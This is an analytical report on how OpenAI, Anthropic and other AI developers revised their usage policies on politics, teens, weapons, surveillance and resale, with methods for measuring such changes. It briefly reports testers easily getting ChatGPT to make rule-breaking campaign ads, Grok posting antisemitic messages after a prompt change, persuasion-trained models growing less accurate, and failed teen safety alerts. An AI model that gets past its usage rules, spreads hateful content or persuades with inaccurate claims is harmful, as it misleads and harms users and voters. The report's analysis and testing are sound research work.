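Ordinary users could still get such material. Engadget cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation that found it was easy to get ChatGPT to break the campaign rules. Before the 2024 US election, the Mozilla Foundation needed about five minutes and a normal ChatGPT Plus subscription to produce personalized campaign ads for a range of invented voters.

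In a blog post that Mozilla quotes, OpenAI explained the rule in this period by saying it was still working to understand how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. The company said that until it knew more, it would not let people build applications for campaigning and lobbying. That reason implies a plan to measure how persuasive the models are and then decide what to allow.

### Intellectual freedom and the end of the persuasion test

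The February 2025 Model Spec took a more permissive approach to political conversation. OpenAI's announcement of it embraced "intellectual freedom", by which it meant that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, however controversial the topic. The model should answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully instead of avoiding them, and it should not promote an agenda of its own. (The revision came a few weeks into Donald Trump's second term, and government pressure over political neutrality is one possible explanation.)

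Explaining the arguments in a political dispute is different from campaigning. A student who asks for the best arguments for and against a wealth tax wants to understand the dispute, and refusing protects no one. OpenAI dealt with persuasion separately, allowing the model to write a persuasive essay for a candidate as long as the essay does not break the rule against targeted manipulation described earlier. On this point the Model Spec was already looser than the contract, which stated no exception for a candidate's essay.

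Two months later OpenAI stopped requiring persuasion tests before releasing a model. The tests were part of its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for measuring dangerous abilities before launch. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, mass-casualty weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical on each risk and could release it only if every rating was medium or lower after safeguards. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion. The model's written arguments had been more persuasive than human-written ones in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall.

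A high rating would therefore have blocked a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would instead manage the risk through the Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These can all help, but none sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI must withhold a model.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the change. Persuasion causes harm gradually and through many messages, so a laboratory score may predict that harm poorly, and a framework designed for catastrophes may be the wrong place to address it. But OpenAI had justified the campaigning rule by saying it did not yet know how persuasive its tools were, and replacing the test partly with usage rules left it with one less way to find out.

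### Did the help article narrow the substitute safeguard?

The rule that OpenAI relied on in April 2025 dated from January 2024. OpenAI records only one revision between then and October 2025, which concerned prohibitions under applicable laws. In October 2025 the company merged its policies into one set for all products, which used a single phrase, "political campaigning", without defining it. The 2026 help article defined it as scaled messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

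On paper, this narrowed the rule. Writing a candidate's stump speech is political campaigning in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI expressly permits it, along with slogans, scripts, talking points and the analysis of campaign data. The definition also omits issues that are not on a ballot. A group that wants to turn the public against immigration or nuclear power in general, without naming a party, seems to fall outside it. The group might still be lobbying, but the article does not define lobbying.

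The word "scaled" refers less to audience size than to how messages are produced and sent. OpenAI asks campaigns to consider whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages in bulk or automates their distribution. A candidate can use ChatGPT to draft a speech that ten million people will watch on television, but not an email to 500 supporters. The article also resolves the forum developer's earlier question, since it bars campaign emails outright, whoever writes them.

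The change is much smaller when compared with OpenAI's practice. Malfacini had described almost the same rule in 2023. The article is in some ways stricter than the 2024 rule because it applies to every user of every product, whereas OpenAI described the 2024 rule as a limit on building applications. The article also kept the restrictions closest to the risk that the abandoned test measured. It bars using OpenAI's services for individualized messages, for deciding which voter should get which message, or for running a public-facing campaign chatbot.

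The help article narrowed the wording of the substitute safeguard, but probably not what OpenAI had understood it to cover. The bigger loss came earlier, when OpenAI dropped a general test of persuasion and relied partly on a rule about elections instead. The test would have been relevant to a chatbot that persuades people to make bad investments or refuse vaccinations, neither of which involves campaigning.

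OpenAI has also changed its reason for the rule. It now says it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Under the old reason, OpenAI could have lifted the limits once it had learned enough about its tools, but now it would have to judge whether society is ready, which is easier to assert because it is harder to measure.

The contract that took effect on 20 November 2026 left the campaigning line alone. The two companies' rules now differ most on honest messages to individual voters:

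| Use | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for a candidate | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A signed letter asking a legislator to support a bill | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Probably barred as lobbying |
| Truthful messages tailored to individual voters | Barred | Barred | Apparently allowed | Barred |
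| A campaign chatbot that discloses it is AI | Barred | Probably allowed without targeting | Apparently allowed | Barred |
| Fake local news sites that support a candidate | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have mostly regulated politics in their products instead of banning campaign work in their terms. Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict the election questions its chatbot would answer. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 forbids misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes that are meant to deceive. Anthropic adopted a similar approach in 2025.

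Meta barred political advertisers from its generative AI advertising tools in November 2023. The rule applies only to Meta's own advertising system, not to what people do with its freely downloadable Llama models. In April 2025 Meta presented Llama 4's greater willingness to discuss debated political and social topics as an improvement.

xAI's clearest change lasted about two days. In early July 2025 it added an instruction to Grok's published system prompt, telling the chatbot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok soon posted antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction. The episode is a loosening and a tightening of political content in a single week, neither of which would appear in a comparison of xAI's contract terms.

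### How persuasive the models are

These rules matter more if models can change people's political views, and experiments published in 2025 indicate that they can, by modest but useful amounts.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), the largest of these studies, included three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared people who had talked to a persuasive model with people who had not. A conversation was roughly 40 to 50% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the average shift was about 16 points. Over a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

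Personalization contributed very little. Giving a model information about the participant, or training it to use such information, added less than half a point on average. Training models specifically to persuade increased the effect by up to 51%, and prompting increased it by up to 27%. The best prompt was an instruction to use plenty of facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

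People are harder to persuade about elections because many have already made up their minds. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points. The scale measures how warmly people rated a candidate, so a 3.9-point shift does not mean that 3.9% of voters switched sides. That shift was still about four times the effect measured for video advertisements in the two previous presidential elections.

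*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found a larger role for personalization in an experiment where 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement. Without them, it did not clearly beat humans. The 81% estimate had a wide uncertainty range, from 26% to 161%, and the much larger British study should probably count for more.

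Participants in all of these studies were paid to read and reply, while most voters would close a campaign's chatbot, so the numbers are too high for real campaigns. But the studies also used models well behind those of late 2026, which may make the numbers too low. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, so newer models may well be more persuasive, though probably not overwhelmingly.

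### Legitimate civic work and the reply about targeting

The case against broad bans is strong. Under the June 2024 text, a parents' group could not ask Claude for help writing to the school board, and a first-time council candidate could not ask it to tidy up a leaflet. Such a rule barely affects well-funded campaigns, because they employ writers. The ban also did little to stop propagandists, who were already willing to lie about who they were. Anthropic's 2025 change addressed this complaint.

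The case for allowing policy research and opinion pieces does not justify dropping the targeting clause as well. Neither requires a profile of each voter, and the 2025 text allowed both while forbidding targeting.

There are two decent arguments against the clause. The first is that it covered harmless work. A charity that uses the voter register to remind people who have moved to register again, each in their own language, is arguably engaged in personalized vote targeting. But Anthropic could have solved that with an exception for non-partisan reminders. The second is that the clause protected voters from very little. If tailoring adds less than half a point, a campaign loses almost nothing by sending everyone the same well-argued message, and rules against falsehood matter more, because the most persuasive models in the British study were also less accurate.

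The second argument works for tailoring the text, but targeting also includes choosing who receives it, which these experiments did not test. Suppose a city has a million voters, 50,000 of them undecided, and a campaign can afford to contact 100,000 people. If it picks names at random, it reaches about 5,000 undecided voters. If a model can sort the register so that one in five people contacted is undecided, the campaign reaches 20,000, four times as many for the same budget, even if every letter is identical. OpenAI prohibits that kind of sorting, and Anthropic apparently no longer does.

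Targeted messages can also mislead without saying anything false. A candidate who plans to widen a road and build a park can tell commuters only about the road and tell families who live beside the road only about the park. In a public speech, an opponent would point out the omission. If the campaign sends 50,000 private letters instead, nobody outside it sees enough of them to notice. Anthropic's ban on misleading information may cover this, but enforcing it would mean comparing letters that are individually accurate. The old clause was easier to apply because it depended on how a campaign chose its audience rather than on what each letter left out.

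## Rules that became stricter over the same period

Anthropic's revision that dropped its ban on targeting voters also banned using Claude to write fire-control software for weapons. OpenAI said in February 2025 that ChatGPT should avoid fewer subjects, and in October 2026 that it would give less detail about past mass attacks. Some of the stricter rules forbid things the companies used to allow, others mostly spell out an existing ban, and a few also loosen a restriction in a way that is easy to miss.

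### Teenagers and people in distress

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) connects them to the launch of GPT-5.2 and to new learning materials for teenagers and parents. According to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*, OpenAI by then faced several wrongful-death lawsuits and had denied the allegations in the one filed in August by the parents of a 16-year-old.

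OpenAI's changes for people in distress mainly affected how ChatGPT responds, starting with the retraining of October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, ChatGPT is meant to offer local crisis resources, encourage the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and direct them to emergency help in the most serious cases. Adults can still talk about despair, so these changes restrict users much less than the rules for teenagers do.

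OpenAI could have barred minors instead. It argued against a ban in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026), comparing it to asking an earlier generation to stay off the internet until 18. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That is a good reason to want teenagers to have access, but weak evidence about risk, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework can also ask it about self-harm.

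The argument therefore depends on whether the protections work. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising parental notifications about dangerous chats, a study mode that parents can control, and less "friend"-like behaviour. Common Sense Media's testing arm ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that other protections failed and some got worse. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert.

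Twelve accounts is a small sample, but if alerts worked half the time, independently for each account, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 4,000. The accounts were new, though, and a system that relies on a user's history might do better with older ones. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer them a safe product.

### The October 2026 limits on weapons and past attacks

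On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying this applies even if the question "appears harmless". OpenAI already planned to answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence. It wants to apply the same limits to users it classes as under 18 even without any warning sign.

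The restriction disadvantages teenagers who have ordinary reasons to ask. For example, a 16-year-old on a school rifle team who asks how to clear a jam is requesting practical information about a weapon, and the announced wording has no obvious exception for sport.

OpenAI also set new limits for all users. ChatGPT will give less detailed answers about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even if the missing details are available elsewhere online. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will refuse to piece together how an attacker obtained weapons and carried out the attack, or to compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs. If someone seems to be fixating on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and OpenAI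 may pause the account after several such chats.

These limits apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so a criminologist gets the same reduced answer as everyone else. This is much more restrictive than the "intellectual freedom" of February 2025. OpenAI probably ignores stated reasons because, as with its rule on tailored persuasion, anyone can invent one. The restriction may still slow some people down, since a chatbot can gather the details from fifty articles in a minute and then answer follow-up questions, though a determined attacker can still read old newspapers.

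OpenAI's teen weapons limits may take longer to arrive than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes OpenAI as "working to apply" them, and the new safeguards were due to start rolling out within weeks. OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, but it gave no breakdown. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

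### Who may resell access to a model

In 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications. It brought back an advance check for one kind of customer in November 2026, when it began requiring services that resell direct access to its models to get its approval.

Resellers make most other rules harder to apply. If a website passes on requests from 10,000 people through a single OpenAI account, OpenAI can't estimate any one person's age from the account's activity, and closing the account over one user would also cut off the other 9,999. The approval process lets OpenAI ask beforehand how a reseller checks its own users.

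Anthropic now forbids unauthorized resale too, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. Its June 2024 policy barred giving access to people in unsupported countries but had no general clause on resale. Stricter rules don't always reduce revenue. Both companies have a financial reason to control resale, since one subscription shared among fifty people replaces fifty subscriptions.

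### Anthropic on hacking and weapons

Anthropic has banned hacking since its first listed policy. The September 2023 text prohibited gaining unauthorized access to computer systems and generating content for malware. The 2024 text kept similar prohibitions, mostly under the heading of privacy. In September 2025 Anthropic gave the subject its own section. It explained that models able to take many steps on a computer brought new risks, including malware creation and cyberattacks, and cited its March 2025 misuse report.

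The current section is modestly stricter than the 2024 text and much clearer about what it prohibits. Its eight prohibitions cover building attack tools as well as using them. A programmer who wrote software for managing a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) but never ran it could have argued under the 2024 text that they had not compromised anyone's security, but the current text clearly prohibits writing it. The section also explicitly allows security research with the system owner's permission, which helps professional testers.

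*Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* reports that the weapons rule changed at the same time, though Anthropic did not highlight the change in its summary. In June 2024, the rule barred customers from using Claude to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons. ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development* preserves the 2025 wording, which names high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new wording also covers delivery processes and ways around export or licensing controls.

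Anthropic's 2025 clause was stricter for people who build weapons but looser for people who lawfully sell them. It dropped the words "market" and "distribute" and limited its ban on acquiring weapons to illegal acquisition. A licensed gun shop that asked for an advertisement for hunting rifles would have been in breach in 2024, but apparently not since September 2025.

The 2026 version of Anthropic's usage policy adds an explicit ban on software and components for operating weapons, including targeting and fire control, and forbids arming drones or other vehicles. Anthropic said it had found several attempts to develop weapons guidance or control software with Claude, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026). The old ban on designing weapons arguably covered such software already. But an engineer who writes only the software that keeps a weapon's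 camera pointed at a moving vehicle can no longer argue that the work is allowed because the software is not itself a weapon.

### Surveillance, and a dispute with the Pentagon

In June 2024 Anthropic barred customers from tracking a person's location, emotional state or communication without consent. The ban now also lists biometrics, movements, online activities and associations, and it covers the analysis of data that somebody has already collected. Suppose an employer has two years of door-badge records and asks Claude which employees keep meeting a union organizer. In 2024 the employer's lawyers could have argued that reading old records is not tracking, but the new wording rules that argument out.

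Anthropic also forbids building or improving tools for prohibited surveillance. Claude may not make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest, whereas the 2024 text mentioned only parole and sentencing as examples. Anthropic says it added the examples because of new patterns of misuse.

Other rules in the section are looser than in 2024. Anthropic used to ban all scoring of people's trustworthiness, and now bans it only without notification or consent. It now allows emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. It used to ban every official law enforcement use except back-office work and the search for missing persons. It now bans a list of specific uses and anything that impairs people's liberty or rights. Anthropic said its 2025 rewrite of the police rules changed nothing in substance, but the wording permits more police uses than it did in 2024.

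Anthropic made its surveillance and weapons clauses more explicit after its relationship with a very large customer worsened. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in February 2026 because it had refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This is among the better evidence that a company kept a rule at a commercial cost. However, Anthropic still reserves the right to tailor restrictions in contracts with government customers, in the same words as in June 2024, so the terms a government agency signs may differ from the published clauses.

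### Physical equipment and high-risk decisions

Anthropic added rules for machinery in 2026. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone, as a press or a vehicle moving among people could. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and it must go into a safe state if the connection to Claude fails. The equipment or a separate controller must set limits on things like speed, force and temperature, so that a mistaken instruction from Claude cannot exceed them. A warehouse that lets Claude steer a forklift at night with nobody watching would break the rules if people might be nearby. Household devices are exempt if the worst they can do is cause discomfort or inconvenience.

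The rules on high-risk decisions became looser in some ways and stricter in others. In 2024 they covered seven broad categories, such as any integration "related to" legal guidance, and required a qualified professional to review advice or decisions that directly affected individuals. In 2025 Anthropic said the duties applied only to consumer-facing uses, not to dealings between businesses. The 2026 policy replaces the categories with eleven defined areas. As Cornelißen notes, Anthropic says the duties are the same as before, but the text now describes them in much more detail. The reviewer must have the authority to change Claude's recommendation and hold a license where the law requires one.

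If Claude recommends paying an insurance claim in full, the insurer no longer needs a human to review it, where the law permits. If Claude recommends paying 90%, a qualified person must review it first. Anthropic dropped this check only where a mistake would favour the customer. The employment area now also includes setting shifts and pay, and automated journalism is no longer on the list. The duties also apply to anyone who uses Claude for such recommendations, so the 2025 exemption for dealings between businesses seems to be gone.

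### From learning of a violation to suspecting one

The September 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to throttle, suspend or terminate access "if we learn that you have violated" the rules. Since November 2026, the company has been able to act "if we suspect that you may have violated" them. Rijo points out that it also added two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access.

Suppose Anthropic's monitoring flags 1,000 accounts for writing malware, and 900 of them did. Under the old wording, the other 100 customers could object that Anthropic had learned of no violation, because there was none. Now Anthropic can suspend all 1,000 under its terms. It probably acted on suspicion sometimes even before the change, since a classifier cannot establish who owns a server. But the wording still matters to a business that depends on Claude and wants to dispute a suspension. Cornelißen argues similarly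 that, across the whole revision, once a rule is explicit, a customer or legal department can hold a product team to it, even if Anthropic regards it as a clarification.

Anthropic also banned sustained and needless cruelty toward its models. It told CBS News that the ban would apply only in extreme cases (*Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*).

### Direction of change by subject

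The table compares the earliest and latest known rules and notes any reversals in between. A dash means there is no dated change to compare, though the rule may still have changed.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content for adults | Slightly looser | Explicit content unchanged; serious fiction about sexual violence looser | xAI looser, then partly tighter |
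| Protection of minors | Tighter | Tighter on sexualization | Meta tighter after a leak |
| Political content | Looser on discussion; narrower wording on campaigning | Looser for honest campaigns; slightly tighter for covert ones | Google and Meta tighter in 2023; Meta's Llama 4 looser in 2025; xAI looser for about two days |
| Weapons and violence | Tighter | Tighter, except on lawful sales | — |
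| Hacking | — | Slightly tighter | — |
| Surveillance and policing | — | Tighter on tracking; looser on scoring with consent and some emotion recognition | — |
| High-risk decisions about individuals | — | Both | — |
| Physical equipment | — | Tighter | — |
| Resale of access | Tighter | Tighter | — |
| Enforcement | Fewer checks before release; more intervention during use | Tighter | — |

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly loosened rules about what adults may read and write, but mostly tightened rules where a child or a third party could get hurt or where a model's output leads directly to an action. The main exception is Anthropic's targeting clause, which protected voters who were not its customers.

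The pattern is suggestive at best. Nearly all the evidence comes from two companies, partly because they publish dated announcements and texts that outsiders can compare. Companies also tend to publicize new protections, so rules they loosened without an announcement are probably under-represented. Counting rows would be misleading too, because hacking, weapons and surveillance could equally be grouped in one row called "dangerous uses". The rows also affect different numbers of people, since far more ChatGPT users will ask for a love story than Claude users will ask for fire-control software.

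## Measuring change in published rules

Counting clauses is an unreliable way to measure how strict a policy is. Anthropic's June 2024 usage policy had five prohibitions in its section on politics, while the November 2026 policy has five on democratic processes and another six on deceptive campaigns. The number of prohibitions more than doubled over a period in which Anthropic lifted its ban on ordinary campaigning. A sound comparison must establish what each clause covers, and people have to do the part of that work that software cannot.

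### From a web page to a list of differences

Researchers first have to decide which documents to compare, because companies keep their rules in different places. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) located the rules of 30 developers by checking each company's terms of service, then the licence of its main model, then any binding document that either mentioned. Google's rules are especially scattered. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, found separate terms for the Gemini API, broader terms for all Google APIs, and a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

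The next step is to obtain a dated copy of each version. For old versions, researchers mostly use the Wayback Machine, a public store of past web pages. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, used it to collect 74 past privacy policies. OpenAI had moved its policy to a new address, so a search under the current address alone would have missed the earlier versions. (The study left out usage policies, but its method works for them too.)

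A web page also contains a lot of text that is not policy. *Declaring terms*, a guide from the free terms-tracking system Open Terms Archive, gives examples. Reddit's user agreement came with a drop-down list of other policies, Twitter's terms contained a hidden paragraph reading "goglobalwithtwitterbanner", and a link in Facebook's terms included a tracking code that kept changing. Unless the researcher strips these out, the software will report a new version whenever one of them changes. Keeping the raw page as well lets the researcher recover anything important that was stripped out by mistake.

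Software can then compare the cleaned texts. The program that Tao and colleagues used ignores sentences that are identical in both versions. It pairs each remaining old sentence with the most similar unused sentence in the new version and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.5, it labels the pair "modified"; otherwise, it labels the old sentence "deleted". It counts any leftover new sentences as additions. The program identified 3,463 edits across the study's policies.

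The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both sentences. Adding "not" after "may" in "Customers may use the service for campaigning" reverses the rule but only lengthens the sentence from 45 characters to 49. The score is 90/94, or about 0.96, so the program would record a slight modification.

Pairing sentences one to one also fails when a company moves or merges its rules. Anthropic's June 2024 rules banned fake reviews in the section on fraud and fake personas in the section on misinformation. In the November 2026 version, a single clause on deceptive campaigns covers both. A program may match that clause to one of the old rules and report the other as deleted. The researcher should therefore search the whole new document before calling a rule removed, and the whole old document before calling one added.

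### Coding each change and checking the coders

A person then gives each change one of four codes: removed, narrowed, widened or added. The codes describe the prohibition, so "narrowed" means the policy became looser and "widened" means it became stricter. A clause that has only moved gets no code. A clause that changed in both directions gets two entries. For example, Anthropic's 2025 weapons rule covered more ways of developing weapons but fewer ways of selling them.

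Two people should code each document independently, because even careful readers miss things in long contracts. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, had two people answer 59 questions about the terms of each of six AI services. The pairs differed on 86 answers, about a quarter of the total. In roughly two-thirds of those, only one person had recorded anything. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms then went through the differences with each pair until they agreed.

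The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben code 40 changed clauses, with these invented results:

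| | Ben: removed | Ben: narrowed | Ben: widened | Ben: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: removed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana: narrowed | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana: widened | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Ana: added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Ana and Ben agree on 36 of 40 clauses, so pₒ is 0.90. Multiplying Ana's total for each code by Ben's, adding the results and dividing by 40² gives pₑ: (8×8 + 12×16 + 12×8 + 8×8) / 1,600 = 0.26. Kappa is therefore 0.64/0.74, or about 0.86.

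The overall kappa looks excellent partly because it includes removals and additions, which are easy to spot. On the 24 clauses that both coders, Ana and Ben, called narrowed or widened, they agree on 20. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa falls to 0.67. All four disagreements are about whether a rule became looser or tighter, which is what the study is meant to measure. A study should report both the overall kappa and the kappa for these clauses.

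Tao and colleagues reported 92.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.92 among coders who sorted edits by topic. They noted that most edits were additions, often in groups, which made the coding easier. Coders who judge the direction of each change will probably agree less often.

### Public archives and their gaps

Few researchers need to collect every page themselves, because Open Terms Archive hosts several collections. *Main concepts* describes how the archive's software saves each page, extracts the terms and records a new version only if the extracted text has changed. *Generative AI Contrib* is the archive's largest collection on AI companies. A law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris started it to study how AI services were responding to draft laws, and volunteers now maintain it.

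Tracking continued after 1 December 2025, the end date given on the collection's page. Open Terms Archive's list of collections shows that only the server moved, from London to Dublin. Because Dublin is in the European Union and London is not, a company that shows visitors different terms by country may appear in the data to have rewritten its terms the week of the move.

The Platform Governance Archive at the University of Bremen runs a second AI collection, which began two months after Anthropic's 2025 rewrite took effect. The archive also runs an older collection on social media and publishes short briefings on individual changes.

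ConductAtlas has the widest coverage of the commercial trackers, though that coverage is mainly American. According to its methodology page, *How the archive is captured and verified*, it stores the original page with a digital fingerprint that would change if even one character were altered. Anthropic's Claude models help classify the clauses. The Ledger, a newsletter for the media industry, is much smaller. It warns readers in *OpenAI and Meta Global Updates* (2026) that language models summarize the changes and that the person who edits the summaries is not a lawyer.

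| Collection | Coverage | Start | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Contrib | 48 AI services, 141 documents | September 2023 | Twice a day |
| Bremen, generative AI | 12 AI services, 56 documents | November 2025 | Twice a day |
| Bremen, social media | 25 services, 116 documents | April 2022 | Twice a day |
| ConductAtlas | 343 platforms of all kinds, 789 documents | March 2026 for Anthropic | Daily |
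| The Ledger | Over 50 companies, over 235 documents | About March 2026 | Daily |

Only the Bremen social media collection was running when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it doesn't cover AI services. The earliest chatbot rules therefore have to come from the Wayback Machine or the companies. Even a running collection can have gaps. Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance* lists the causes: a company moves a page or blocks access to it, a redesign breaks the extraction, or new clutter gets through the filters.

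Some companies keep old versions of their policies online. Anthropic does, and it links each version to the one before it. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) found that, among romantic chatbots, only Grok gave the public access to its earlier terms. Independent copies are still useful, because a company decides which versions to list.

Trackers' summaries are useful as alerts but weak as evidence. In May 2026, ConductAtlas' *Election and Political Influence Restrictions* quoted Anthropic as forbidding rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", but Anthropic's usage policy at the time had no such clause. The entry was marked "hash verified", but a hash can only show that the stored page has not changed, not that a quotation came from it. To its credit, ConductAtlas has since withdrawn some of the clauses it had published from this document, but anyone who relied on them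 earlier would have had the wrong baseline.

### Why eleven prohibitions can be looser than five

Anthropic's political rules show that counting prohibitions can be very misleading. The totals run from five to eight in the September 2025 version and then eleven, which looks like steady tightening.

Coding the clauses shows that Anthropic removed two of the five prohibitions in the 2024 section, those on advocacy and lobbying. It merged a third, on smear campaigns that use false information, into broader rules against falsehood. It kept and slightly widened the other two, on disrupting elections and on false information about voting. Several of the six clauses on deceptive campaigns restate rules found elsewhere in the 2024 policy, while others, such as the one on hidden sponsorship, go further.

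A tally of the codes would show more tightening than loosening, but it gives every clause the same weight. The two removed clauses covered nearly all persuasive political writing, from a presidential campaign's advertisements to a tenants' leaflet, while one of the new clauses covers only people who sell deceptive campaigns as a service.

Commercial scores have a similar weakness. ConductAtlas' *Policy Drift Analysis* reduces eight months of Anthropic's changes to three significant ones and rates one negative for consumers and two neutral. It isn't obvious who counts as a consumer, since ending the ban on targeting voters would please a campaign manager but not a voter who hates targeted letters.

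### Scoring a fixed list of uses

A better measure starts with a list of concrete things people want to use AI for. Two people independently score each use under every version of the policy as allowed, conditional (allowed if the customer meets a stated requirement) or forbidden, and report kappa as before. The table shows this method applied to nine uses under Anthropic's policy. A question mark means the wording can be read more than one way.

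| Use | June 2024 | November 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaflet asking residents to support a smoke-alarm law | Forbidden | Allowed | Looser |
| A candidate's fundraising email, identical for every supporter | Forbidden | Allowed | Looser |
| Truthful letters tailored to individual voters | Forbidden | Allowed? | Looser |
| Automated calls in a synthetic voice, asking people to vote for a candidate | Forbidden | Conditional | Looser |
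| Local news that Claude writes and publishes automatically | Conditional | Allowed | Looser |
| A library's neutral guide to the candidates, checked by staff | Allowed | Allowed | None |
| Posts that give a false polling date | Forbidden | Forbidden | None |
| Fake accounts that pose as local residents | Forbidden | Forbidden | None |
| Truthful articles praising a company that secretly paid for them | Allowed? | Forbidden | Tighter |

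Five uses became easier, one became harder and three stayed the same. This result matches a clause-by-clause reading much better than the increase from five prohibitions to eleven does.

The scores on ordinary campaigning also match Anthropic's statements. In *Elections readiness* (2024), the company said that customers could not use Claude to promote a candidate, party or issue, or to solicit votes or contributions. By April 2026, Anthropic was testing its models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests, and it gave creating campaign content as an example of a legitimate request.

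The paid articles are the hardest to score. In 2024 Anthropic forbade "deceptive or misleading digital content", and one coder could argue that hiding the payment makes an article misleading even if every sentence is true. Another could reply that the clause's examples were fake reviews, comments and media, and that a genuine article by a real author is none of these. If the first coder is right, the use was already forbidden and nothing in the table became stricter. The researcher should publish disputed scores like this one instead of settling them privately.

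The main objection to this measure is that whoever writes the list can decide the result. If the list had five kinds of covert campaign and one leaflet, Anthropic's policy would look stricter or unchanged. The best protection is to settle the list before the new version comes out, and to draw it from requests people actually make or from past disputes rather than from the policy's headings. New uses will still appear as models improve, and the researcher can add them as long as the older versions are scored on them too.

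Publishing the whole table is also better than reducing it to a single number. An average would require deciding how much weight to give leaflets relative to fake news sites, and readers will disagree about that.

### False alarms

Many recorded policy changes do not alter the rules. On 23 May 2026, the policy tracker ConductAtlas logged a new version of OpenAI's usage policies because the page's language menu had changed. In March, it had logged the loss of a heading in *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026). The two captures it compared were three minutes apart, and the missing heading was ConductAtlas' own name for the document, so the tracker had probably changed its extraction method. ConductAtlas correctly described both changes as cosmetic, but a count of its entries would include them as two policy updates.

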